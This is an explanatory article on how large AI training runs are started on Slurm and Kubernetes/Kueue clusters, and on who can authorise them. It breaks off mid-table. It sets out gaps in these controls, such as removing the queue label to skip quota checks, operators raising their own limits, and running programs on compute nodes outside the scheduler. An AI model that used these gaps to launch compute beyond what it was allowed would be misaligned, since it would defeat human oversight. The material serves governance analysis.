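# How large AI training runs are started, and who has the authority to start them

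## What it takes to start a large training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. In a large run, thousands of processors work through a body of data, often for weeks, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model fits the data well. On a shared pool of machines, a large run starts the same way as a five-minute test. Someone sends a request to the software that manages the machines, and the software starts the program once enough of them are free. AI developers publish little about who can send that request, who limits its size, or whose consent the organisation expects beforehand.

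### Machines, jobs and runs

The processors are accelerators, chips designed for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks consist of. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A node is one server, typically with several accelerators, and a cluster is many nodes connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a mid-sized cluster in Japan with 100 nodes of eight GPUs each, which a single language-model project had exclusive use of. Usage is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, so a program that occupies four of those nodes for an hour uses 32 GPU-hours.

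Software called a scheduler starts the program on each server, so nobody has to log in to 100 servers and do it by hand. The scheduler queues requests and determines which processors each one gets, and when. The Japanese cluster runs Slurm, an open-source scheduler from scientific supercomputing. Other developers use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers (programs packaged with everything they need) on many machines, and add queueing software to it.

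A job is one request to a scheduler to run a program on stated resources for a stated time. A run is the whole training of one model. A run rarely finishes in a single job, because hardware breaks. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, reports a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a 1,024-GPU job, against 47.7 days for an eight-GPU job, and projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs. These figures are for one company's older hardware, but on any hardware, the more parts a job depends on, the sooner one of them fails.

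Training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the training state from which a run can resume. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, a checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the running statistics used to compute each update, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators. If all of this is restored on the same hardware and software, the resumed run should produce exactly the same model as an uninterrupted run.

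Interrupted runs often resume without anyone's involvement. The Kempner Institute's *SLURM distributed setup* describes a single option that makes Slurm put an interrupted job back in the queue, and a counter that records how many times this has happened. At Meta, Slurm automatically reschedules a large, high-priority job after a hardware failure, and may preempt hundreds of lower-priority jobs, which means stopping them to free their processors. So one human decision to start a run can lead to many restarts that nobody decides on individually. Microsoft AI's training framework, You Only Launch Once, is designed to avoid these restarts by replacing failed workers with standbys inside the same job. It apparently does not always succeed, since manual requeues appear among the failures the company tracked.

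### How large is large

The same report allows a reasonably firm estimate for one recent run. MAI-Base-1 is the model that Microsoft AI trained first and then turned into MAI-Thinking-1. Its main pre-training phase covered 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) on 8,192 GPUs. The duration has to come from two other published figures, a goodput of 90.0% and a total overhead of 51 hours. Goodput here means the ideal training time divided by the time that actually elapsed, so if the 51 hours are the missing tenth,

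$$\frac{51}{1-0.90}=510 \text{ hours elapsed}, \qquad 510-51=459 \text{ hours productive},$$

$$459 \times 8{,}192 \approx 3.76 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

The GPUs were occupied during the overhead too, which brings the total held to about 4.18 million.

The derived figure of 459 hours can be checked with a standard rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token), so its training would take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At roughly 20% of peak speed, the rate Microsoft AI gives for this model, 8,192 of its GPUs would need about 425 hours. This is a little under 459, about as expected, because the rule leaves out some of the work.

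The Microsoft run would have taken a single GPU about 430 years. Konishi and colleagues cite 1.08 million GPU-hours for BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs of an older type. The Microsoft run used more than three times as many GPU-hours, on much faster chips. It finished in about three weeks, so a reviewer who checked once a month could have missed it entirely.

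### What else wants the cluster

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is only one use of the machines. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the hardware in an RL job produces the attempts. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 of the 4,864 GPUs did this and the other 768 updated the model. Evaluation jobs test finished or partly trained models. Other jobs prepare data, and many of these hardly need a GPU.

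Small experiments are the most common kind of training run. Developers test design changes on smaller models first. Microsoft AI does this on what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that starts at 365 million active parameters. A change that helps a small model often doesn't help a large one, so developers need to test it on progressively larger models before they trust the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes that people often call such preparatory work "derisking runs".

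As a result, a small share of jobs uses most of the GPU time. On the Japanese cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that 76.9% of jobs ran on a single node but used only 1.8% of GPU time, while jobs on 17 nodes or more made up 3.3% of jobs and used 73.3% of the time. That was one project on one cluster, but the pattern at Meta was similar. Jobs on 256 GPUs or more took over 66% of GPU time on one of its clusters and over 52% on the other. Someone overseeing most of the compute on such a cluster would need to look at only a small fraction of the jobs.

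Those large jobs are not always the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research spending on compute for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and the figures measure spending, which differs somewhat from computation because experiments tend to leave processors idle more often. Still, most of the money clearly goes to other work, including some large runs. MAI-Base-1 was the fifth major generation of its design, and Microsoft AI had already used 4,096 GPUs on the second and 8,192 on the fourth. A rule that applied only to the runs behind released models would miss other jobs of the same size.

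### From an idea to a running job

The details depend on the scheduler, but the sequence is much the same everywhere.

1. A researcher writes the training code, or more likely edits code that already exists, and fills in a configuration: the size of the model, the learning rate, the number of steps.
2. The researcher points the program at the data. Earlier jobs have usually cleaned it and put it on storage that every node can read.
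3. The researcher states the resources the job needs, such as 32 nodes with eight GPUs each for seven days.
4. Submission follows, often as one typed command. The scheduler checks that the account has the right to use the queue it names.
5. The job waits. The scheduler weighs its priority against that of other jobs and its size against a quota, the most compute that a user, project or queue may hold or consume. Microsoft AI's system also tries to find neighbouring racks, since a job scattered across a building communicates more slowly.
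6. When the processors are free, the scheduler starts the program on all the nodes. The copies find one another over the network, load the latest checkpoint if there is one, and begin.
7. Someone watches. The main instrument is the loss curve, a plot of the model's prediction error as training goes on.

On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of all GPU time, while jobs that failed accounted for 0.3%. Konishi and colleagues explain that it is hard to know in advance how many steps a model needs, so people set the limit high and stop the job when the training curve flattens or the run is no longer useful. In practice, the time limit in the request is a poor guide to how long a big job will last, because someone watching the curve decides day by day whether to continue.

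All the checks in this sequence are checks that software performs. A second human being takes part only if the organisation has added one.

### Three kinds of authority

At least three kinds of authority are involved in starting a large training run. Launch permission is the technical right to submit a job that the scheduler will accept. Compute allocation is the management decision on how much compute each team or project gets. The go-ahead is the organisation's decision that a particular large run should start or continue. The term "launch authority" covers all three.

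Suppose an engineer at an AI lab has an account that can submit jobs to the pre-training queue. Last month the head of infrastructure gave that queue a quota of 8,000 GPUs. The chief scientist has not decided whether the next model is ready to train. If the engineer submits the job now, it will start, because her account is valid, the quota is large enough, and the scheduler has no record of whether the chief scientist approves. The chief scientist may not have an account on the cluster, in which case he could not start the run himself. The head of infrastructure may know nothing about the model except how many GPUs its team asked for.

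Compute allocation usually reaches the software as a quota, which the scheduler can enforce. The go-ahead may exist only in a meeting or a message. An organisation can tie it to the software, for instance by keeping the quota small until the decision has been made, and in a team of five the same person may hold all three kinds of authority. But different people can easily hold them, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. When a chief executive announces that a run will wait, the public learns about the go-ahead but not whose account could start the run.

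Many software companies require a colleague to review a code change before it can be merged. They enforce this through continuous integration (CI), a system that automatically builds and tests code when someone proposes or merges a change. Training jobs commonly reach the scheduler without this kind of review, partly because most are short experiments that would finish before a reviewer looked at the request.

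A second approver is someone, other than the submitter, whose consent the system requires before it will start a job. A colleague whom the engineer is supposed to ask is not a second approver if the scheduler would accept the job regardless.

### What developers disclose

Public evidence on all this is limited, even when a developer describes its systems openly. Microsoft AI names its queueing software, explains how one queue can borrow idle racks from another and how the owner reclaims them, and lists what operators can see of a running job. Its account of scheduling does not cover which employees may submit a job on 8,192 GPUs, or whether anyone else has to agree. Denain and Wu write that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and two of their three cases rely on documents that the companies filed in order to sell shares.

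A claim is *documented* if the developer has published it, *reported* if it comes from the press, and *inferred* if it follows from how the software works. For example, Microsoft AI has documented that its scheduler applies quotas. One might infer that a researcher there could start a very large job alone if it stayed within the quota, but this inference would be shaky because a company can add an approval step without mentioning it in a technical report.

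## Starting a job through Slurm

To train a model for up to a week on 32 nodes of a Slurm cluster, with eight GPUs per node, a researcher needs a login, a script of about a dozen lines and one typed command. This part of the launch process is well documented because the company that develops Slurm publishes its manuals. But the manuals describe the software as it ships, and every organisation configures it differently.

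### From the login node to the controller

One of these manuals, SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide*, describes the machines involved. People prepare and submit jobs on a login node, a shared machine where they do no heavy computing. The controller runs the central Slurm program, which keeps the queue and assigns processors. The compute nodes do the training, and each runs a small Slurm program that starts and stops work on that node.

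Organisations can let people submit jobs from their own workstations, but this risks exposing Slurm's secret key. By default, every node shares this key, and Slurm's components use it to authenticate their messages. Someone with root access (full administrative control) to a machine that holds the key can read it, and could then run jobs as root on the cluster. Every other check in this section depends on keeping the key away from ordinary users.

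The script for the job might look like this. It is an illustration, and the account, partition and file names are invented.

```
#!/bin/bash
# The account to charge, the group of nodes, the service class
#SBATCH --account=language
#SBATCH --partition=train
#SBATCH --qos=normal
# 32 nodes, 8 GPUs on each, one copy of the program per GPU
#SBATCH --nodes=32
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8
#SBATCH --ntasks-per-node=8
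# Stop after seven days at the latest
#SBATCH --time=7-00:00:00

srun python /shared/language/train.py --config /shared/language/model.yaml
```

The lines that begin with `#SBATCH` are options for Slurm, and the last line is the command that does the work. The researcher saves the script as `train.sh` and types `sbatch train.sh`. According to SchedMD's manual page, *sbatch*, the command finishes as soon as the controller has received the script and given the job a number. The job may not have any processors at that point.

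Slurm copies the batch script to the controller but none of the user's other files. The training program, `train.py`, stays on shared storage until the job starts. If a colleague edits it while the job is waiting, the job runs the edited version.

The script isn't a complete record of the request either. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, command-line options override those in the script. Running `sbatch --nodes=64 train.sh` would therefore double the number of nodes requested without changing the file.

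### What the controller checks

According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the controller first runs any submit plugins, which are optional code that can change or reject a request. It then validates the options for this user, including the partition and the limits. If the job has the highest priority of those that could run, the controller immediately tries to find nodes for it. Otherwise it only confirms that the job could run on an empty cluster, then queues it. The researcher gets a job number or an error almost at once.

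A Slurm job request carries the researcher's numeric user ID, which an authentication service (MUNGE, by default) verifies. This shows which account sent the request, but not who was using the account, or whether anyone was, because an automated program running under it would pass the same check.

**Account and association.** An account in Slurm is more like a budget line than a login. Accounts can form a hierarchy, with "chemistry" and "physics" both under "science". An association is a database record that links a user to an account on a particular cluster, and optionally to one partition. Most limits apply to associations. If the researcher has no association with the `language` account, Slurm can reject her job.

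Slurm enforces the limits in its association database only if a setting called `AccountingStorageEnforce` is turned on, and it is off by default. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* explains that without it, Slurm runs jobs under the policies in each cluster's own configuration, so the partition rules still apply. Even with enforcement on, a limit has no effect unless someone has configured it at some level. An administrator has to set up quotas deliberately, so a new cluster may well run for a while without them.

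A **partition** is a set of nodes that works as a queue, with its own permitted users, maximum job size and maximum duration. SchedMD shows a small cluster with two partitions, one for jobs of up to 30 minutes and one for jobs of up to 16 hours, both open to every group. An AI developer could put most of its GPUs in one partition and open it only to a named group, which is probably the simplest way to restrict who can launch large jobs.

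A quality of service (QOS) is a named service class that can have its own priority, limits and preemption rules. Each association has a list of the QOSs its jobs may use.

**Limits.** Slurm can cap many quantities, and the settings below matter most for training. Some have longer names in the manuals because they apply to any countable resource, which Slurm calls a trackable resource (TRES).

| Setting | What it caps | What happens at the limit |
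|---|---|---|
| `GrpTRES` | GPUs that a group's running jobs hold at one time | New jobs wait until the group releases some |
| `GrpTRESMins` | GPU-minutes that the group consumes over time | Slurm kills the group's running jobs, and new ones wait |
| `MaxTRESPerJob`, on a QOS | GPUs in a single job | The job waits, or Slurm refuses it if the QOS has a flag for that |
| `MaxWallDurationPerJob`, on an association | How long a single job may run | Slurm refuses the job at submission |
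| `GrpSubmitJobs` | Jobs that the group has running or waiting | Slurm refuses further submissions |

The researcher's job would count against the first two limits by holding 256 GPUs and, over a full week, using 256 × 7 × 24 × 60, or about 2.58 million, GPU-minutes. Killing a week-old job because its group has run out of minutes is wasteful, so Slurm has a `safe` option. With it on, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining GPU-minutes would cover the job's full time limit.

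A cap on GPU-minutes looks like a fixed budget, but by default it isn't one. Slurm gradually forgets past consumption, with a half-life of seven days. If a team holds *N* GPUs without a break, its recorded consumption therefore rises towards a ceiling:

$$N \times \frac{7 \text{ days}}{\ln 2} \approx 10.1\,N \text{ GPU-days}.$$

With decay on, the recorded usage of a team holding 256 GPUs levels off at about 3.7 million GPU-minutes. Without the `safe` option, a cap of four million would therefore never stop that team, even after years. An administrator who wants a budget that runs out has to turn the decay off. Slurm can now do so for one kind of resource at a time, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for the tool that edits these records.

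For most limits, Slurm checks the partition's QOS first, then the job's QOS, then the user's association, then the account, and uses the first value it finds. If the researcher's own association caps each job at 64 GPUs but she also has access to a QOS that permits 256, the higher limit applies when she submits under that QOS. A QOS can also multiply an association's limits, so that a cap of 30 processors becomes 60. Anyone auditing who could start a large job would need to check which QOSs each person can use, because the personal limits alone could be badly misleading.

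If an administrator limits a specific type of GPU, Slurm doesn't apply the limit when a user asks only for "a GPU". SchedMD attributes this to the software's design and suggests a submit plugin that forces users to name the type.

### How Slurm orders the queue

A job that passes validation may still wait for days. Slurm normally ranks waiting jobs by a weighted sum, which SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* sets out in full. With the less common terms left out, it is

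$$P = w_a f_a + w_f f_f + w_s f_s + w_p f_p + w_q f_q - \text{nice}.$$

Each factor *f* is a number between 0 and 1, and an administrator chooses each weight *w*. The factors here are age (how long the job has waited), fair-share (how little the user's account has used compared with its promised share), size, partition and QOS. Users can adjust the last term, the nice value, for their own jobs.

The manual's sample configuration has a weight of 10,000 for fair-share, 1,000 each for age, size and partition, and zero for QOS. The age factor reaches 1 after two weeks. Suppose the researcher's job has waited for one week on a 100-node cluster, and her team has recently used far more than its share. A colleague from a team that has used less has just submitted a one-node job to the same partition. Taking the size factor as the fraction of the cluster's nodes that a job requests, the sums are:

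| | Researcher's job | Colleague's job |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1,000 × 0.50 = 500 | 1,000 × 0 = 0 |
| Fair-share | 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000 | 10,000 × 0.60 = 6,000 |
| Size | 1,000 × 0.32 = 320 | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| Partition | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| **Priority** | **3,820** | **7,010** |

The colleague's job ranks first, and a longer wait wouldn't change the order by itself, because another week adds at most 500 points to the researcher's job. With these weights, her team's past usage affects its priority much more than anything about the job itself.

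A privileged user could change the order in seconds. Ordinary users can only lower the priority of their own jobs, but privileged users can raise a job's priority by giving it a negative nice value. A value of −3,200 would raise the priority of the researcher's job to 7,020, just above her colleague's.

Fair-share affects only the order of the queue, so an account that has used more than its share can still run jobs when machines would otherwise be idle. A hard cap such as `GrpTRES` applies even when machines are idle.

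Slurm first evaluates jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs in higher-tier partitions. It uses priority, the weighted sum, only to order jobs that are tied on all three.

Large jobs are hard to schedule because 32 nodes rarely become free at the same moment. A Slurm setting called backfill lets smaller jobs use idle nodes while a large job waits, provided they won't delay its expected start. Backfill relies on the time limits that users put in their scripts. People training models often set these much too high, as users of the Japanese cluster did, so Slurm's estimate of when nodes will become free is too late.

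### From allocation to a running program

Training needs all its nodes at once because every copy of the program has to exchange results with the others. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* calls this gang scheduling, but Slurm's manuals use that phrase for a mode in which several jobs take turns on the same processors.

Once Slurm has assigned the 32 nodes, it runs the batch script, but only on the first of them. The `srun` command in the last line spreads the work to the rest, in these steps:

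1. `srun` asks the controller for permission to start a job step, which is a set of tasks inside the job's allocation.
2. The controller returns a digitally signed credential that lists the resources the step may use.
3. `srun` sends the credential and the name of the program to the Slurm program on the first node. That node verifies the signature and forwards the request to the others.
4. Each node confirms that nobody has cancelled the job in the meantime.
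5. Each node starts a helper process, which switches to the researcher's user ID, sets up the environment and launches `train.py`. With eight copies on each of 32 nodes, 256 copies are now running.

The controller takes no direct part in the last three steps, which SchedMD says is meant to reduce the controller's load. The credential authorises the researcher to use these nodes but does not specify which program she may run on them.

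Besides `sbatch`, a user can run `salloc`, which requests nodes and usually opens a command line once it has them. The user can then start one program after another for as long as the allocation lasts. An example in SchedMD's user guide requests 1,024 nodes this way and names no program except the command-line shell. Any check of the training code at submission would miss a job like this, because the request doesn't identify the code.

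Some tools for parallel programs can start their processes over ordinary remote logins, outside Slurm's monitoring and control. Slurm doesn't by itself prevent people from logging in to compute nodes, although SchedMD offers a module that blocks users from nodes that Slurm hasn't assigned to them. Without this module or an equivalent, a person who can log in to the nodes directly may be able to run a program there without submitting a job.

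### Who can change the limits

Slurm has three levels of special privilege above the ordinary user, which SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes briefly.

| Level | What the person can change |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Their own jobs: submit them, cancel them or lower their priority |
| Account coordinator | Users, sub-accounts and limits within one account; can also cancel or requeue its jobs, or charge them to a different account |
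| Operator | Any user, account or limit in the database; reservations; who else is an operator |
| Administrator | Everything an operator can change, and anything on the running controller, as if logged in as root |

A coordinator can't raise a limit above the parent account's, but has a lot of freedom below it. If the `language` account has a quota of 1,000 GPUs and no tighter rule applies, its coordinator could probably let one user, even herself, use all of them.

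Universities often give this role to the people who run research groups. BYU Office of Research Computing's *Slurm Account Coordinator* explains that every faculty member at Brigham Young University coordinates their own group's account. An AI company might similarly let a team lead divide the team's quota without asking the infrastructure staff. This is a guess, but the software makes it easy to do.

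Operators can raise any association's limits, and the change takes effect immediately. The `sacctmgr` tool prompts for confirmation before saving a change, but the operator who typed the command can confirm it or use an option to skip the prompt. The tool can list past changes, so a colleague could find out afterwards who raised a limit, but the normal procedure doesn't require the colleague's consent beforehand. An operator who also has an ordinary association could therefore raise a quota and then submit a job that uses it.

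Lowering a limit affects later jobs but not running ones. Deleting an association immediately cancels all its running and waiting jobs. Operators and administrators can also cancel individual jobs, according to Slurm documentation that Buckley (2018) quotes on the software's mailing list in *SLURM Operator Role (to cancel SLURM Jobs)*.

Operators' other important power is to create reservations. SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide* explains that a reservation sets aside particular resources for chosen users, accounts, QOSs or partitions during a stated period. An operator could use one to keep half a cluster free for a planned training run. The reservation would implement management's decision about compute allocation directly in Slurm, with a start date and a list of permitted users or accounts.

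Operators may be spread across departments rather than belonging to a small central team. CERN's *Reservations*, a help page at the particle physics laboratory, says that each department should have one operator, who grants reservations to users on request. This is convenient, but under SchedMD's definition of the operator level, someone made an operator to book time for physicists can also change the limits of every other group in the same Slurm database.

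Administrators can also change Slurm's configuration while it is running, using the `scontrol` command. Most of the command's functions work only for root or an administrator, according to Ubuntu's *scontrol* manual page. These restricted functions include changing the partition rules that ordinary users can't avoid by choosing another account.

### Meta's research clusters

Meta's 2024 paper *Revisiting Reliability* is one of the more detailed published accounts of Slurm at an AI developer. It describes two clusters as Meta ran them at the time. RSC-1 had about 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, a chip from 2020, and served machine learning in general, including some prominent language models. RSC-2 had about 8,000 A100s and was mainly for computer vision.

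Meta's researchers submitted jobs either by writing a shell script and using `sbatch`, as in the example above, or by using submitit, a Python wrapper that creates the submission from inside a Python program. Both methods sent jobs to the same scheduler, presumably under the same limits.

The allocation for a project set the maximum number of GPUs its group of users could have. A larger allocation also gave the project's jobs higher priority in the queue, though priority depended on a job's age and other factors too. Both mattered because the clusters were busy, with average utilisation of 83% on RSC-1 and 85% on RSC-2.

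Every job could be preempted after two hours and had to end after seven days. The two-hour rule let short experiments run without being preempted, while longer jobs depended on their priority to keep running. The seven-day limit prevented any single job from occupying the machines indefinitely.

Slurm's `--dependency` option lets a user submit several jobs in one sitting, each to start when the one before it ends. Microsoft's 510-hour pre-training run would need at least four jobs under the seven-day rule, and a user could submit all four this way. Unless Meta had disabled the option, the rule wouldn't have required anyone to reconsider a run each week.

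Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day on RSC-1 and 4,400 on RSC-2, an average of roughly eight a minute across both clusters. Nobody could read them all, but almost all were far smaller than the largest, which used 4,000 GPUs or more. The daily total therefore doesn't show much about how hard it would be to review only the largest jobs.

The study's description of the scheduler covers quotas, priority, preemption and maximum job lifetime, but doesn't mention approval by another person. Meta said it designed the clusters for ease of use and simplicity, and an approval step for routine jobs would have fitted poorly with those goals. As with Microsoft AI, it is unclear whether a member of a large project could start a job on thousands of GPUs without another person's approval.

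It is also unclear how far these arrangements applied to Meta's most important runs. By the time of the study, Meta had built two 24,000-GPU clusters for generative AI and trained newer language models outside RSC-1 and RSC-2. A cluster reserved for a few very large runs may have tighter access controls than one that runs thousands of experiments a day.

### What Slurm does not examine by default

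The checks described so far determine whether a person may use resources, but Slurm doesn't check what the program does with them. A request for 32 nodes for a week looks the same whether `train.py` trains a language model, evaluates one or simulates the weather. The account and partition names may hint at the purpose, but people choose those names, and they may not match what the job does.

Slurm doesn't check whether anyone has reviewed the code. It has no built-in connection to a company's code review system, so it will run a file that a researcher edited five minutes ago and nobody else has approved. Reviewing the submitted script may not cover all the code the job runs, because the script can call other files, and an interactive allocation can run programs that didn't exist when the job started.

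By default, Slurm also doesn't check whether a second person has approved the job. `sbatch` has an optional comment field where the researcher could write "approved by the chief scientist", but a default installation would store the comment without verifying it. An organisation can add a check, for example with a submit plugin that rejects large requests or places them on hold.

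## Starting a job through Kubernetes

On a Kubernetes cluster, the same researcher would describe her job in a file called a manifest and submit it with one command. The next step depends on the software the organisation has added, because Kubernetes has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's queue with its team quotas and fair-share rules.

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and all the containers in a pod run on the same node. In training, a pod often takes up a whole node. A namespace is a named part of the cluster. It often belongs to one team, and administrators can attach permissions to it.

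### The manifest

This manifest requests the same 256 GPUs as the Slurm script. It is again an illustration with invented names.

```yaml
apiVersion: batch/v1
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: language-run
  # The team's part of the cluster, and the queue to join
  namespace: language
  labels:
    kueue.x-k8s.io/queue-name: training
spec:
  # 32 pods, all running at once and numbered from 0
  parallelism: 32
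  completions: 32
  completionMode: Indexed
  template:
    spec:
      restartPolicy: Never
      containers:
      - name: trainer
        # The packaged program, and the command that starts it
        image: registry.example/language/trainer:12
        command: ["python", "/app/launch.py", "--config=/app/model.yaml"]
        # 8 GPUs for each pod
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
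```

Each node creates its container from a package called the image. Here the image includes the training program, whereas the Slurm script pointed to a file on shared storage. In each container, `launch.py` starts eight copies of the program, one per GPU.

The file doesn't state the total of 256 GPUs, so a person or program checking the job's size has to multiply the number of pods by the GPUs in each. The manifest also has no time limit. Kubernetes doesn't require one, and the sample training manifest in *KEP-5547*, a Kubernetes design proposal, doesn't include one.

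### What Kubernetes checks

The researcher types `kubectl apply -f job.yaml`. The `kubectl` tool sends the manifest to the API server, the program that receives all requests to the cluster. The Kubernetes documentation sets out what happens to the request:

1. The API server authenticates it, for example from a certificate or a token, and so obtains a username. Kubernetes keeps no list of users, so their identities have to come from somewhere else, such as the company's login system.
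2. It checks whether a policy authorises this user to take this action, which here means creating a job in the `language` namespace. The policy often takes the form of role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators define roles and assign them to people or groups.
3. Admission controllers, which are modules that can change or reject a request, examine it in turn.
4. The API server validates the result and stores it. The job now exists, but none of its containers are running.

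The authorisation step does not check the contents of the manifest. If a researcher may create an eight-GPU job in a namespace, this step will also let her create one with 8,000 GPUs. Admission controllers can read the whole manifest, so a rule about job size has to be set there or in the queueing software.

Admission control also suits rules that should have no exceptions, because a rejection from any one admission controller blocks the request. By contrast, a request needs approval from only one authorisation module, even if the cluster has several.

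Some organisations may have researchers use an internal tool that fills in the manifest for them. The tool's request would go through the same checks, but possibly under the tool's identity instead of the researcher's, because Kubernetes can authorise programs as well as people. If the tool submits every job this way, Kubernetes can't distinguish between researchers, so the tool would have to check which jobs each researcher may start.

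### Why training needs more than plain Kubernetes

Kubernetes suits services such as websites, where each copy of a program is useful by itself. A site missing one of its 32 web servers may run a little slower. But a training job that needs 32 pods with eight GPUs each can't begin with 31, so 248 GPUs sit idle until the last eight become available.

Plain Kubernetes can easily leave training jobs stuck with only some of their pods running, because it has historically created and placed a job's pods independently of one another. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) gives the example of two experiments that each request an entire cluster. Kubernetes might start half the pods of each, and then neither could make progress.

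Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on, deals with this by default by keeping a job suspended, with no pods, until it can reserve quota for all the job's pods at once. According to Kueue's *Overview*, the add-on determines when a job waits, when Kubernetes may create its pods and when to preempt it. Kubernetes' own scheduler still chooses the node for each pod.

This release from the queue is called "admission" in Kueue, but it is separate from the admission control that Kubernetes applies when a request arrives. A job can pass admission control in under a second and then wait days for Kueue to admit it.

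Reserving quota isn't always enough to start a job, because quota is only a total. Kueue's *All-or-nothing Scheduling* describes a cluster with eight free GPUs, four on each of two nodes. A pod that needs eight GPUs passes the quota check but then gets stuck indefinitely, because neither node has room for it. Kueue has an optional feature that checks the free space on individual nodes and racks before admitting a job. It also has an optional timeout. If some of a job's pods still aren't ready when the timeout expires, Kueue stops the job, releases its quota and puts it back in the queue. Amazon's managed training service uses the timeout, according to AWS's *Using gang scheduling in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance*.

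Kubernetes' developers are now adding all-or-nothing placement to the main software. Kubernetes' *KEP-4671* describes a scheduler that holds back a group of pods until it has found room for all of them, and releases their places if it can't do so in time. The feature was experimental and off by default in version 1.35, according to Kubernetes' *Gang Scheduling*. Kubernetes' developers plan to let users request it for ordinary jobs in version 1.38 without enabling anything first, provided a feature it depends on is ready. A job that doesn't request it would still start with whatever pods fit. AI developers with several teams would probably still need something like Kueue, because this feature doesn't provide team quotas.

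Once Kueue admits the researcher's job, Kubernetes creates the pods and assigns each to a node. The nodes download the image and start the containers. The copies of the program then have to find one another. At OpenAI in 2021, a job looked up its pods once, at startup. If any of them died, the whole job halted and had to restart from a checkpoint.

### Queues, quotas and borrowing

Users submit jobs to a local queue, which belongs to one namespace. Each local queue feeds a cluster queue, which has the quota. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* explains that users can't submit to a cluster queue directly. In the manifest above, `training` is a local queue in the `language` namespace.

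Each cluster queue has its own share of a resource, called its nominal quota. Administrators can group cluster queues into a cohort, whose members may borrow one another's unused quota. A borrowing limit caps how much a queue can borrow. Reclaiming means preempting jobs that run on borrowed quota so that the lending queue can use it again.

Suppose two teams share 512 GPUs. The language team's queue has a nominal quota of 192 and a borrowing limit of 96, so it can hold at most 288. The vision team's queue has a nominal quota of 320 and no borrowing limit, so it could hold all 512 if the language team had nothing running. At the start, vision jobs are using 200 GPUs.

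| Event | Language | Vision | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the researcher submits | 0 | 200 | 312 |
| Kueue admits her 256-GPU job, which borrows 64 | 256 | 200 | 56 |
| Vision submits an 80-GPU job, with reclaiming off | 256 | 200 | 56 |
| The same, with reclaiming on | 0 | 280 | 232 |

The new job would bring the vision team to 280 GPUs, well within its quota, but only 56 GPUs are unused. Kueue does not reclaim quota by default (*Cluster Queue*), so the vision job has to wait. An administrator can instead let a queue reclaim quota from any job, or only from lower-priority jobs.

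When Kueue is set to reclaim GPUs from any job, it preempts the researcher's entire job to make up a shortfall of 24 GPUs, because her program can't run on fewer than 256. The job loses any work since its last checkpoint, and it can't restart straight away because only 232 GPUs are unused. If the language team had been running many small jobs, Kueue could have stopped just a few of them.

Borrowing also makes nominal quota a poor guide to the largest job someone could start. With no borrowing limit, one member of a small team could use every GPU in the cohort when the other teams aren't using their quotas. A queue can borrow even if its nominal quota is zero.

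The researcher may also be able to bypass Kueue by deleting the label that names the queue. By default, Kueue does not manage jobs without this label, so Kubernetes starts creating pods without any check against the team's quota, though some other limit may still stop her. Administrators can configure Kueue to suspend unlabelled jobs until someone adds a queue name, as described in Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName*. They can also set up the admission policy in Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* to reject these jobs at submission.

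### Who can grant access or raise a quota

Installing Kueue creates two main roles, according to Kueue's *Setup RBAC*. Batch users can manage jobs and view queues. Batch administrators can manage cluster queues, local queues and Kueue's records of waiting and running jobs.

An administrator assigns a role by creating a binding, which links the role to a person or group. In Kueue's example, one binding gives everyone in the group `team-a@example.com` the user role in the team's namespace. Kubernetes can take group membership from the company's login system. Someone who manages that group but has no role on the cluster, possibly a person in the IT department, could therefore give a new member permission to launch jobs.

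An ordinary batch user can submit jobs but can't let anyone else do so. A team lead with permission to create role bindings in the namespace could add colleagues. This wouldn't raise the team's quota, because the quota is set in cluster queues, which are outside any namespace.

Kueue's documentation suggests that a team lead might be allowed to edit local queues but only view cluster queues. In Kueue's sample configurations, cluster queues accept jobs from every namespace. If an organisation copied these settings, a team lead who could create local queues could probably connect one to another team's cluster queue and use its quota. Administrators can prevent this by listing which namespaces each cluster queue accepts.

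**Queue administrators** can change any team's nominal quota or borrowing limit. One who can also submit jobs could raise a quota and then use it, much like an operator in Slurm. Kueue's documentation says that only cluster administrators should create cluster queues, but the standard batch administrator role also permits it, so batch administrators and cluster administrators may not be the same people.

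**Cluster administrators** configure how Kubernetes authenticates and authorises users, and which admission controllers run. They could give themselves any role or turn off a check, so every limit in this section depends on them. Kubernetes can keep an audit log of actions on the cluster, which would help colleagues notice such a change afterwards.

### Microsoft AI's scheduling stack

Microsoft AI has published one of the fuller accounts of large-scale training on Kubernetes. Its 2026 report divides the work among several layers of software:

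| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
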